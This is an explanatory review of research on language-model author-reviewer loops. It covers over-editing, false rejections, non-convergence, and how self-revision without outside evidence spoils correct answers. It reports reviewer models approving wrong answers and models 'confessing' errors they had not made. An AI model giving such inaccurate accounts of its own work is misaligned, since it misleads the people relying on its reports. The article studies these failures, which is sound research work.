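# Over-editing and non-convergence when language models review and revise each other's work

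## How an author-reviewer loop works and how it fails

In an author-reviewer loop, one large language model writes a draft, another model (or the same one under different instructions) criticises it, and the first model revises it. The exchange repeats until some rule ends it. Developers have used these loops on code, mathematics, dialogue and question answering, and they often improve the work. But a loop can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, rewrite work that had nothing wrong with it, or run until a limit cuts it off because the reviewer keeps finding something to fix.

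The author is the model that writes and revises the work. Papers also call it the writer, generator, implementer or fixer. The reviewer is the model that criticises the work and may approve it. It is also called the critic or judge.

### From draft to exit

The loop starts with a task and a draft. The reviewer gets both and returns a list of findings, each of which reports a single fault. A finding may be false. For example, the reviewer might report a crash that cannot happen, and this can look just like a real fault to the author. A verdict that correct work is faulty is called a false rejection.

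The author then uses the findings to revise the draft. One review followed by one revision makes a round. The reviewer writes a new list of findings for each new version, and the rounds continue until a stopping rule applies. That rule may be a round cap (four rounds, for example), a check that successive drafts have nearly stopped changing, or the reviewer's approval. Some systems add an approval gate, which holds the work until a reviewer or another person accepts it or it passes a test.

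Nothing in this basic arrangement compares the final version with the first. The loop hands over whatever the author wrote last.

### Self-Refine and the expectation that loops would settle

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out an early and much-copied version. A single model plays both roles, with no extra training, and works from three prompts:

```
y0     = M(generate, x)
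fb(t)  = M(feedback, x, y(t))
y(t+1) = M(refine, x, y0, fb0, ..., y(t), fb(t))
```

Here M is the model, x is the task, y(t) is the draft after t revisions and fb(t) is the feedback on that draft. The feedback prompt contains worked examples and an instruction to write comments that are specific (they point to a phrase or a line) and actionable (they propose a concrete change). In one illustration, a function adds up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The model comments that this is slow and proposes the formula n(n+1)/2, which it then uses in the refined code. The refine prompt includes all previous drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. After each review, the loop ends if it has reached a preset number of rounds or if the feedback contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four iterations in their experiments.

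"Self-Refine" tested having a model review and revise its own drafts on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over the same models' first drafts. The feedback seems to have contributed to the gain, because ChatGPT's score on reversing the sentiment of a text fell from 43.2 to 0 without it.

The gains behind that average varied widely by task. GPT-4's dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6 on a measure of human or model preference. On school mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, the three models gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. Part of the gain on the other tasks may come from weak first prompts. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) revisited the task of writing a text that covers a long list of given concepts. When their opening prompt stated the full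 requirements, a single draft scored 81.8, and refining it with the original prompts lowered the score to 75.1.

People expected such loops to end by themselves partly because human writers redraft a letter a few times and then send it. Madaan and colleagues use this comparison to motivate their method, Self-Refine, and *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes a loop that polishes the output progressively and stops at a preset count or once quality converges. Early gains in the Self-Refine experiments also shrank after the first round. The average score for making code faster rose from 22.0 to 27.0, then to 27.9 and 28.8, which suggested that there was less left to improve. *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (2024) argued that repeated instructions to self-correct reduce a model's uncertainty until its performance levels off.

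Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, still write that deployed systems converge in one or two passes of critique, but they give no data. They also call for a stopping criterion "to prevent over-editing or oscillation", which seems unnecessary if the loop converges on its own.

All of this evidence concerns averages and scores. Even when the average gain shrinks, the reviewer may keep reporting findings, and the changes it asks for may do harm.

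### An invented example

The following case is invented, and simpler than anything a developer would bother to put through a loop. The task is to write a function that returns the average of a list of numbers, and the instructions state that the list always contains at least one number. The author writes:

```
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The author's first version of the function is correct and complete. In round one, the reviewer accurately reports that it crashes on an empty list, but the instructions rule out empty lists. The author adds a check that returns 0 for an empty list. The check makes the function longer without changing its answer for any list it will receive.

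In round two, the reviewer warns that the list might contain missing values, which Python writes as `None`, although nothing in the task suggests this. The author adds a line that keeps an item only `if x`, a common shorthand for dropping empty values. Python also treats zero as empty here, so the new line removes every zero, and the average of 0 and 10 becomes 10 instead of 5.

The reviewer misses this. In round three it objects that returning 0 for an empty list hides a mistake by the caller, which is a fair complaint about a line that exists only because of round one. The author replaces the 0 with an error message, and a cap of three rounds ends the loop:

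```
def average(numbers):
    numbers = [x for x in numbers if x]
    if not numbers:
        raise ValueError("empty list")
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The list [0, 0] originally gave 0. After round two it still did, but only because the faulty filter emptied the list and the check returned 0. Now it produces an error. An empty list also stops the program, as it did in the original, so a fourth review could repeat the finding from round one.

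The reviewer's complaints are modelled on real ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) sorts the reasons models give for rejecting correct code. The categories include requirements the task never stated, far-fetched edge cases, runtime errors with no evidence in the code, complaints about rounding, and complaints about speed when nobody asked for it.

### Three failures

The example contains three failures, which need separate names because they can occur apart.

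A round of review and revision can make a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct. Two probabilities describe how often each happens across many tasks. The retention rate is the probability that a correct answer stays correct after a round, and the repair rate is the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. A loop with a decent repair rate can still do harm if most of the answers were right to begin with. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, the retention rate is 90 per cent and the repair rate is 50 per cent. On average, one round then repairs 5 answers and spoils 9.

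In round one, sound work was rewritten for no reason. This is over-editing, which means changing more than is needed to fix a fault, or changing anything when there is no fault, even if the result is still correct. Accuracy scores do not reflect over-editing, because the longer function passes every test that the shorter one passed, but someone has to read and maintain the extra lines.

The loop also showed no sign of ending. A loop fails to converge when the reviewer never stops requesting changes. Non-convergence does not necessarily damage the work. A reviewer and an author could switch between two equally good phrasings forever, wasting only money. A loop can also stop quickly on a wrong answer that the reviewer fully approves.

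### Four things that may settle

People who call a loop "converged" may mean that the text has stopped changing, that average accuracy over many tasks has levelled off, that the reviewer reports no more findings, or that the quality of the particular piece of work has stopped changing. In practice, one of these can happen without the others.

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, recorded up to six rounds on each of 60 test questions that require facts from more than one passage. A program converted every draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance between consecutive drafts on a scale from 0 to 2. The distances shrank quickly, with a median of 0.022, and 80 per cent fell below 0.06, the threshold Shrivastava used for "no real change". Yet a rule that ended the loop only when the reviewer approved used all six rounds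 on every question, because the reviewer was still not satisfied after the text had more or less settled.

Whether a text has settled depends on how change is measured. One question asked whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, and the correct answer is no. The author's reply grew from 16 words to 82, then 110, then 162. The distance in meaning between the last two versions was only 0.007, so the answer had settled by that measure even though its word count had grown by almost half.

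On a quality scale from 0 to 1, first drafts averaged 0.700 and sixth drafts 0.670, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the best-scoring draft for each question would have raised the average to 0.785, so scores varied within runs even though the average hardly changed. Some of that gap must be noise, since the highest of six unreliable scores will tend to overstate quality. A single model of 8 billion parameters, very small by current standards, did the writing, reviewing and scoring, and Shrivastava concedes that short factual answers leave little room for improvement. The experiment shows that the text can settle while the reviewer's findings do not, but it cannot show how often this happens with stronger models or longer work.

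Average accuracy can hold still while individual answers keep changing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe accuracy from round to round with a short formula:

new accuracy = old accuracy × retention rate + (1 − old accuracy) × repair rate

Suppose a loop answers 200 questions with a retention rate of 90 per cent and a repair rate of 30 per cent (invented figures again). If 150 answers are right, the next round spoils 15 of them and repairs 15 of the 50 wrong ones. Accuracy stays at 75 per cent in that round and every later one, although 30 answers change between right and wrong each time. The loop looks stable on average, but whether a particular question gets a right answer can depend on the round in which the loop stops.

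The reviewer can also stop reporting problems while errors remain. In the Self-Refine experiments, ChatGPT's feedback on mathematics problems was "everything looks good" in 94 per cent of cases, while its first answers were right in about 75 per cent. If both figures cover the same problems, at least 19 in every 100 answers were wrong but received this feedback. This is the opposite of false rejection, and it means that an empty list of findings does not prove the work is good.

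### Judgment and outside evidence

Running the invented function on 0 and 10 and checking whether the result was 5 would have caught the error. The reviewer had only its own reading of the code as evidence.

Huang and colleagues use the term intrinsic self-correction for when a model revises using only its own judgment, with no test, tool, human or answer key. They found that accuracy on reasoning tasks tends to fall under these conditions. They contrast this with external feedback, which includes comments from other models. That distinction is awkward for author-reviewer loops, because a second model may notice something the first missed, but its comment is also a model's judgment and can be mistaken in the same way.

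Outside evidence, a narrower term, means information that the models did not produce by judgment alone, such as a test result, a compiler's error message or a human decision. A loop with two different models and no tests therefore has no outside evidence, even though it is not, strictly speaking, intrinsic self-correction. Huang and Zhou similarly distinguish loops that exit on a subjective judgment of quality from loops that exit when an external check passes. An external check can still miss errors. For example, a test suite that never tries a zero would pass the broken function.

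### Five explanations

There are five proposed explanations for these failures, and more than one may be true. The first is that a model without outside evidence cannot reliably tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, so every request to revise puts the correct ones at risk. The second is that each round of revision preserves a roughly constant share of correct answers and repairs a roughly constant share of wrong ones, so average accuracy moves towards a level set by those two rates, which may be above or below the starting point. The third is that reviewers report faults because they are instructed to find them, whether or not the work has any. The fourth is that authors change more than the findings call for, and the extra changes introduce new errors. The fifth is that loops fail to end because the reviewer keeps no record of earlier decisions and nobody in the loop has the authority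 to reject a finding for good.

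## The case that models without outside evidence spoil correct answers

A model that cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones cannot tell which to leave alone, so revision is riskiest where most of its first answers are right. Huang and colleagues made this argument in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the results are out of date, but researchers still disagree about what caused them.

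They started by asking why a model that can correct its own reasoning doesn't give the correct answer the first time. They argue that a well-trained model with a well-written prompt already gives about the best answer it can under those conditions. A request for review adds no new information about the problem, only more text for the model to respond to, which may pull it away from a good answer.

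The opposing view is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. Someone who cannot solve a crossword clue may still see that a proposed answer has too many letters. If the same is true of models, reviewing an answer should help even without new information.

### Revision with an answer key

In early experiments, self-review seemed to help. Kim and Baldi (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, had a model repeatedly criticise and improve its own output. According to Huang and colleagues, this added about 7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and about 15 on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer options each.

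Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce these gains on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA, and 100 from HotpotQA. The HotpotQA questions require several facts, and the models had to answer them from memory. Each model first answered the question. A second prompt told it to review its answer and find problems, and a third told it to improve the answer based on those problems. The review and revision ran for at most two rounds. GPT-3.5 answered every question, but to save money the researchers gave GPT-4 only a random 200 from each of the two larger sets.

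In the first runs, as in the earlier work, the experimenters checked each answer against an answer key and stopped the loop once the answer was right. They then removed the key and ran both rounds on every question. The table shows the percentage of right answers in each case.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Up to two rounds with key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
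| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the key, and every score was lower than the first answer after two rounds without it.

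The loop used the answer key to stop as soon as an answer was right, so no right answer went through a review. This guaranteed a retention rate of 100 per cent, and accuracy could not fall however bad the reviews were. Wrong answers got up to two more tries.

Huang and colleagues replaced the revisions with random guesses to show how little this proves about a model's judgment. Once the answer key has ruled out the first of five options, a guess among the other four is right a quarter of the time. If that guess is wrong, another among the last three is right a third of the time. Two rounds of guessing therefore correct half of the wrong answers. Starting from GPT-3.5's first answers on CommonSenseQA, guessing reaches 87.9 per cent, close to the 89.7 that the model reached by reviewing its work. Starting from GPT-4's, it reaches 91.0, well above the model's own 85.5. GPT-4 corrected 7 of its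 36 wrong answers, while guessing would have corrected about 18.

Such a key can exist in practice. Good tests give a programmer outside evidence, so the programmer can stop revising when the code passes. But someone who already has the answer to a mathematics problem has little reason to ask a model for it.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found similar help in other well-known results. In one case the experimenters created the feedback by comparing the model's response with the correct answer. The survey concluded that no major study had shown models improving their answers to general tasks through their own feedback under fair conditions. *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023) also reported, from a separate analysis, that the strongest models of the time struggled to correct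 themselves.

### How a review spoils an answer

GPT-4's right answers on GSM8K fell from 191 out of 200 to 183, then to 178. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so spoiling one right answer in twenty would have outweighed repairing every wrong one. If the loop repaired all nine, it must have spoiled 22 others to end at 178.

In two word problems, GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers, correcting one and spoiling the other. In the first, Christina invites 16 friends to a party, needs 0.75 gift bags per guest, and pays $2 a bag. The model first answered $18, then its review reported a mistake and gave the right total, $24. In the second, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four cost $5. The model's first answer for 30 days was $75, which is right. Its review wrongly reported that multiplying $2.50 a day by 30 days was a mistake. The model then multiplied the daily cost by 15, the number of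 four-yogurt packs, and changed its answer to $37.50.

In a third problem, about sheep in three cities, the model apologised for a mistake, repeated the same sums and kept its correct answer of 260. So GPT-3.5 said it had made an error in all three problems, although only one of its original answers was wrong, and it then spoiled one of the two correct answers. Because the examples were hand-picked, they don't show how often each outcome occurs, but they do show why an author model could not rely on such a confession.

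The counts for all of GSM8K show a smaller effect. After two rounds, GPT-3.5 had kept its first answer on 74.7 per cent of the problems. When it changed an answer, it more often spoiled a right one than repaired a wrong one. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, because the repairs made up for most of the damage and some changes only replaced one wrong answer with another.

The drop was much worse on CommonSenseQA, where GPT-3.5 went from about 925 right answers to about 465 in a single round. One question asks what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person would result in. The model first chose "puncture wound", the answer in the key, but on review it reasoned that fencers in a match use blunted swords and switched to "competition". Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the wrong options, which are often related to the question, so a model looking for a problem with its answer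 can easily find a plausible alternative. Mathematics problems don't come with such a list, so the fall to 38.1% accuracy, though the most striking result in the experiment, is probably the least representative.

### How much depends on the review prompt

In these runs, Huang and colleagues told the model to find problems, whether or not there were any. They also tried two more neutral prompts with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. In the first, they told the model to decide whether its answer was correct and to look for problems only if it was wrong. In the second, they told it to verify the answer and explain. After two rounds, accuracy was 75.4 per cent with the first prompt and 74.4 per cent with the second, compared with 74.7 per cent with the original prompt and 75.9 per cent with no revision. They then tested GPT-4-Turbo and the open model Llama-2. Every review prompt they tried lowered accuracy on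 reasoning tasks, by varying amounts.

GSM8K may have been a poor place to look for an effect of wording. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, compared three sets of prompts on six benchmarks, with one round of revision. The first set was the original "find problems" wording. The second asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. The third avoided both words and asked the model to verify whether the response was the most appropriate one, then to answer the original question again. On CommonSenseQA the differences were large:

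| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.92 | 66.34 | 72.56 | 76.00 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.11 | 73.55 | 82.80 | 84.60 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 75.18 | 62.65 | 73.30 | 75.27 |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 66.01 | 66.83 | 66.67 | 66.67 |

For three of the four models, scores fell by about 10 points or more with the "find problems" wording and did not fall with the neutral wording. This weakens any claim that revision without outside evidence must spoil answers, because a good part of the drop came from how the request was worded.

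The result with the neutral wording is much weaker evidence that models can repair their answers. GPT-3.5 gained 0.08 points, or one more right answer in 1,221. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the four models gained between 0.6 and 1.1 points, which Liu and colleagues report as statistically significant. A few individual gains were much larger. GPT-3.5 rose from 31 to 47 on 100 HotpotQA questions, and from 83.25 to 88.83 on a test of whether statements about sport are plausible. So models sometimes improved their answers using only their own judgment, but the neutral wording mostly prevented harm.

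Huang and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They accept that some prompt will probably raise scores on a given benchmark, but they argue that searching for it brings in human feedback or training examples, and that the same effort could be put into improving the first prompt. This objection is strong against a prompt tuned to one benchmark, but weaker against Liu and colleagues, who used one neutral wording throughout and chose it on the general principle that the prompt should not hint at either verdict.

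Liu and colleagues also objected that Huang and colleagues left temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, at the default of 1. With GPT-3.5, Liu and colleagues found that a higher temperature had little effect on first answers but made revised answers worse. They think this is because GPT-3.5 tended to give its verdict before its reasons, so a chance "no" could lead it to reasons for changing a correct answer. GPT-4-Turbo tended to reason first, and temperature made little difference to it.

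Temperature cannot explain all of the drop in scores. Even at a temperature of zero, GPT-4-Turbo's GSM8K score fell from 94.5 to 89.5 with the "find problems" wording, a drop similar to GPT-4's in the original experiment.

The model version also matters. Huang and colleagues chose a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 because the March version, when given the same review prompt, almost always declared its first answer correct. Such a model would spoil few correct answers and fix few wrong ones. The measured loss is therefore specific to the model, prompt and temperature, and a figure such as 38.1 can't be assumed to apply to another loop.

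### Comparisons at equal cost

One round of this procedure takes three calls to the model instead of one, and two rounds take five. An improvement over the first answer does not justify the extra calls if the same number of calls, used another way, could improve it more.

Huang and colleagues applied this test to multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. They compared it with majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which the model answers the question several times independently, without any criticism, and the most common answer is chosen. On GSM8K, with nine responses for each method, debate scored 83.0 per cent and voting scored 88.2. GPT-3.5 scored 75.9 with single answers in the main experiment, so comparing debate only with single answers would have made the exchange of criticism look valuable.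 Huang and colleagues suspect that debate gains mostly from having several answers to choose between.

This result counts against author-reviewer loops, but it also complicates the argument that a model cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Voting uses no outside evidence either. It works because independent attempts agree on the right answer more often than on any particular wrong one, so how often the model repeats an answer is a clue to whether the answer is right. The model's output therefore contains some information about its reliability, even if prompting the model to review a single answer extracts that information poorly.

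The other fairness test used a better first prompt for the Self-Refine task of writing text that covers a long list of concepts. In the original experiment, the first prompt lacked a clear instruction to include every concept, but the reviewer had to identify the missing ones. The reviewer was therefore passing on an instruction that the author should have had from the start. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence requiring every concept, the first draft covered more of them than the revised text in the original experiment, and revising that draft lowered its coverage.

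Kamoi and colleagues make the same criticism of other work. In several studies of removing harmful content, for example, the experimenters did not ask for harmless text in the initial prompt. Revision may still help someone stuck with a bad first draft, but these studies do not show that a model can improve on its best effort.

Some of the evidence for self-correction also supports this case. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer CommonSenseQA without explaining itself, it scored 75.35 per cent. A review in which the model reasoned before giving a verdict raised the score to 75.92 per cent, but simply asking for an explanation in the first prompt gave the same result. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared a range of correction methods with a plain request to reason step by step and found the request competitive in both accuracy and efficiency.

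### Where the argument is weaker

Some of the original losses are too small to mean much. GPT-4's drop on CommonSenseQA, from 82.0 to 80.0, is a net loss of four questions out of 200. GPT-3.5's drop on HotpotQA is one question out of 100. HotpotQA's marking also accepted only an exact match with the expected answer, so a revision that added a few harmless words could count as an error. GPT-4's loss on GSM8K and GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA are much harder to attribute to chance, and the case rests mainly on these two.

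Huang and colleagues limit their claim to reasoning. They accept that revision can help a model change the style of a text or make it safer. They explain that a model can often judge whether a response is inappropriate but may struggle to find the error in a chain of reasoning, so whether revision helps depends on how well the model can check that kind of work.

Kamoi and colleagues reach a similar position in their survey of the wider literature. Checking is much easier than answering when a response can be broken into parts. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name by asking itself where that person was born, which is easier than recalling the whole list correctly. Similarly, anyone can check a solution to a puzzle that asks for 24 from four given numbers by doing the sum. They conclude that many real tasks lack this property. Stav, Berlowitz and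 colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found a matching pattern in newer models, which spoiled a right answer in at most 2.1 per cent of cases on logic problems with easily checked solutions and in up to 13.25 per cent on other benchmarks.

Revision can lower scores even on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Kamoi and colleagues consider writing a sentence with a few required words well suited to self-correction, since anyone can see whether the words are there. Yet on the longer version of that task, revision lowered the score from 81.8 to 75.1. The model may have misjudged which required words were missing, or dropped some while rewriting the text to fit others in.

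The main experiments also used one model as both author and reviewer, so they cannot show whether a different model that misses different errors would spoil fewer answers as a reviewer. The survey by Kamoi and colleagues suggests that the problem is mostly in the review. Prior studies widely agree that models revise well when the feedback is reliable, but a model prompted to criticise its own work seldom gives reliable feedback.

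## The case that repeated revision settles at a predictable accuracy

Yang and colleagues argue that the damage an unreliable reviewer does levels off as the revision loop continues. Each round makes some right answers wrong and corrects some wrong ones. As right answers become scarcer, there are fewer to spoil and more wrong ones to correct, so the losses and gains eventually balance. If the shares of right answers kept and wrong answers corrected stay constant across rounds, one round is enough to calculate the accuracy at which the loop will settle.

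### Deriving the settled level

Suppose the current answer to a question has probability p of being right. After a round of revision, a right answer stays right with a probability equal to the retention rate, and a wrong one becomes right with a probability equal to the repair rate. The new probability of a right answer is therefore p × retention + (1 − p) × repair.

Averaging over a set of questions gives the accuracy formula from the first section, with average rates in place of the rates for one question. Everything up to this point is true by definition. Yang and colleagues then assume that the two averages stay the same in every round.

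Accuracy stops moving when a round spoils as many answers as it repairs:

accuracy × (1 − retention) = (1 − accuracy) × repair

Solving this for accuracy gives the settled level. Subtracting the settled level from both sides of the original formula shows that each round multiplies the remaining gap by retention − repair. After t rounds, then:

```
settled level = repair / (1 − retention + repair)

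accuracy(t)   = settled level
                + (retention − repair)^t × (first accuracy − settled level)
```

The smaller the difference between the two rates, the faster accuracy settles. After ten rounds, about 35 per cent of the gap is left if the difference is 0.9, and almost none if it is 0.2.

Suppose 90 per cent of first answers are right and the repair rate is 0.30. The table compares retention rates of 0.95 and 0.99 (the figures are invented).

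| Round | Accuracy with retention 0.95 | Accuracy with retention 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 92.1% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 95.7% |
| Settled level | 85.7% | 96.8% |

If revision makes one right answer in 20 wrong instead of one in 100, final accuracy is 11 points lower, and that difference determines whether the loop improves accuracy at all. The level where accuracy settles is an upper bound, as Yang and colleagues call it, only for loops that start below it. The loop in the middle column starts above that level, so its accuracy falls.

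### When another round helps

A round raises expected accuracy only if accuracy is still below the settled level. The same condition can be written as a comparison of two ratios:

repair / (1 − retention) > accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, propose running another round only if the ratio of the repair rate to the spoiling rate exceeds the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this threshold rises steeply with accuracy. At 75 per cent accuracy, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 3 to 1, so the repair rate must be more than three times the spoiling rate. At 95 per cent, it must be more than 19 times as high. Because the repair rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, a loop that starts at 95 per cent accuracy and spoils more than one right answer in 19 is certain to lose accuracy.

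This fits GPT-4's drops in accuracy on GSM8K, where it had only nine wrong answers to fix. Reitich notes that one can't tell from the published accuracies whether the first round fixed none of them or all nine, so GPT-4 may have been very bad or very good at fixing its mistakes.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (questions about cause and effect). The models revised their answers once without outside evidence, and Zhang counted separately the correct answers they spoiled and the wrong answers they fixed. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark.

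Results for two of Zhang's models show how much the effect of revision depends on starting accuracy. Both models corrected 35 per cent of their wrong answers. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B changed only 5.4 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell 1.1 points from 89.3 per cent. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so with 19.1 per cent of its right answers on GSM8K, yet gained 25.5 points because it started at 17.4 per cent. If these rates held in later rounds, the 70B model's accuracy would fall to about 86.5 per cent and the 8B model's would rise to about 65 per cent.

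The second gain probably overstates the benefit of revision. The starting accuracy of 17.4 per cent is very low for school mathematics, and Liu and colleagues measured 46.8 per cent for an older model of similar size on the same benchmark. Much of the improvement may have come from a bad first attempt, as in the Self-Refine task with the incomplete first prompt.

*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) uses the same mathematics to argue for very long loops. If a wrong answer is more likely to become right than a right one is to become wrong, enough rounds will lead to a state where most answers are right. That is true, but "most" can mean little more than half. With a repair rate of 0.10 and a retention rate of 0.95, accuracy settles at 67 per cent, which is a large improvement from a start of 20 per cent but a large drop from 90. The argument works best for hard problems, where few first answers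 are right. Even there, progress can be slow. With rates of 0.02 and 0.995, accuracy approaches 80 per cent but takes about 27 rounds to close half the gap between its starting point and that level.

### Tests of the formula

Yang and colleagues tested their formula with eight models and eight datasets. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen-Max and five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The datasets covered mathematics, programming, following instructions, general knowledge and common sense. They prompted each revision by asking the question again. They ran five rounds and sampled five responses to each question to reduce the effect of chance. They then compared the measured accuracies with a curve calculated from the first round alone.

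They report that the two curves matched closely, judging by a plot of both. The test is fairer than fitting a curve to all five rounds afterwards, although the first point is bound to match. Cost kept them from running all 64 combinations of model and dataset.

Yang and colleagues also drew three corollaries from the formula and tested each:

- **The end does not depend on the start.** They gave Llama3-8B first answers of which 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent were right. Accuracy converged to the same level each time.
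- **A smaller difference between the rates means faster settling.** Llama3-8B had a smaller difference than Qwen2.5-7B and came closer to its settled level within five rounds.
- **With perfect retention, accuracy tends to 100 per cent.** They simulated this by stopping as soon as an answer was right, and accuracy rose towards 100 per cent.

The first result is the most informative, because it means that improving only the first draft should not improve the final accuracy of a long loop with the same two rates. The third result, which uses the answer-key arrangement that Huang and colleagues criticised, is close to true by construction.

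The rates also depend on the prompt. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama3-8B "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, its accuracy fell with each round towards a level below its starting point. They suggest testing several prompts and choosing the one whose accuracy settles highest. But accuracy still settled at modest levels with the better prompt, and they write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction". They think outside feedback is more promising because it can bring the retention rate closer to 1.

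### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

Liu and colleagues were more hopeful, concluding from tests with neutral prompts at zero temperature that models can generally correct themselves. Both conditions are ways of raising the retention rate, and the reasoning behind them is easier to assess by considering their effect on that rate.

One hypothesis is that a prompt such as "find problems" makes a model reverse a fixed share of its decisions, whether or not the answers are right. If 90 of 100 answers are right and the prompt causes 5 per cent of all answers to change at random, an average of 4.5 right answers become wrong. On average, at most 0.5 wrong answers become right, and only if every wrong answer that changes is corrected. A neutral prompt would avoid these extra changes.

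The argument about temperature is similar. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model would judge its answer correct with probability q. At temperature T the probability becomes

q^(1/T) / (q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T))

If q is 0.8, the model calls the right answer wrong one time in five at a temperature of 1 and about one time in 17 at 0.5, and the rate approaches zero as the temperature does. Lowering the temperature therefore protects a right answer that the model is already more likely to keep than reject. If the model is more likely to reject the right answer, a lower temperature makes rejection more likely still, and at zero the model would reject it every time.

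Liu and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model, on mathematics and logic. With neutral prompts, the average gain was 0.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 4.3 for the 7-billion and 11.7 for the 14-billion. They suggest that larger models correct themselves better, but caution that the evidence is limited. Another possible explanation is that the largest model had more wrong answers to repair, since it began at 73.7 per cent and the other two at about 81. After revision it was level with the 7-billion model.

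Zhang's experiment on prompts is harder to reconcile with a universal ability to self-correct. Eleven models revised the same BoolQ answers under five instructions, and average accuracy fell with all five, though least with the neutral one. As the instructions to switch answers became more forceful, the number of right answers spoiled rose more than the number of wrong answers fixed. Neutral wording therefore seems to limit the damage, but it does not guarantee a gain. The small gains that Liu and colleagues found also came from a single round, so they give little reason to expect improvement from a second or third.

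### A still average with moving answers

Individual answers keep switching after accuracy settles, as in the earlier example of 200 questions. In the loop that settles at 85.7 per cent, about 4.3 per cent of all answers change from right to wrong each round, and as many change from wrong to right. If these rates are the same for every question, a right answer lasts 20 rounds on average and a wrong one just over three. Over ten rounds, about 40 per cent of the answers that began right will have been wrong at some point.

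There is still good reason to stop revising once accuracy levels off, but a loop set to run until every answer stops changing would never end.

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) describes how, in practice, a model might correct a mistake in the first round and introduce a different one in the third, finishing with about the same accuracy it started with. More rounds did not consistently help, whether the models wrote their own answers or chose from a list.

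### Text that settles

Some evidence suggests that the text itself can also settle, at least when there is no reviewer. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference ten times each, at both the model's default temperature and zero. They also ran 15 abstracts from 2020 at zero, in case the 2025 abstracts already read like a language model's writing.

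They measured each edit by the number of single characters to insert, delete or replace to get from one version to the next, divided by the length of the longer version. At a temperature of zero, the average edit shrank from 5.9 per cent in the first round to 0.03 per cent in the tenth. At the default temperature it followed this curve:

edit size ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

Here t counts the rounds from zero. The first term shrinks by about 60 per cent every round, and the second is a constant floor. In an abstract of 1,200 characters, the floor amounts to about eight characters per round, enough to swap a word or move some punctuation. Wu and colleagues call the process "textual relaxation", by analogy with a physical system coming to rest. The curve fits the averages very well, but with three adjustable parameters and only ten averages, the fit is weak evidence for this particular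 shape.

| Abstracts and temperature | At least one round with no change | No change in the last round | Average last edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, default | 47 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 0.55% |
| 2025, zero | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 0.03% |
| 2020, zero | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.10% |

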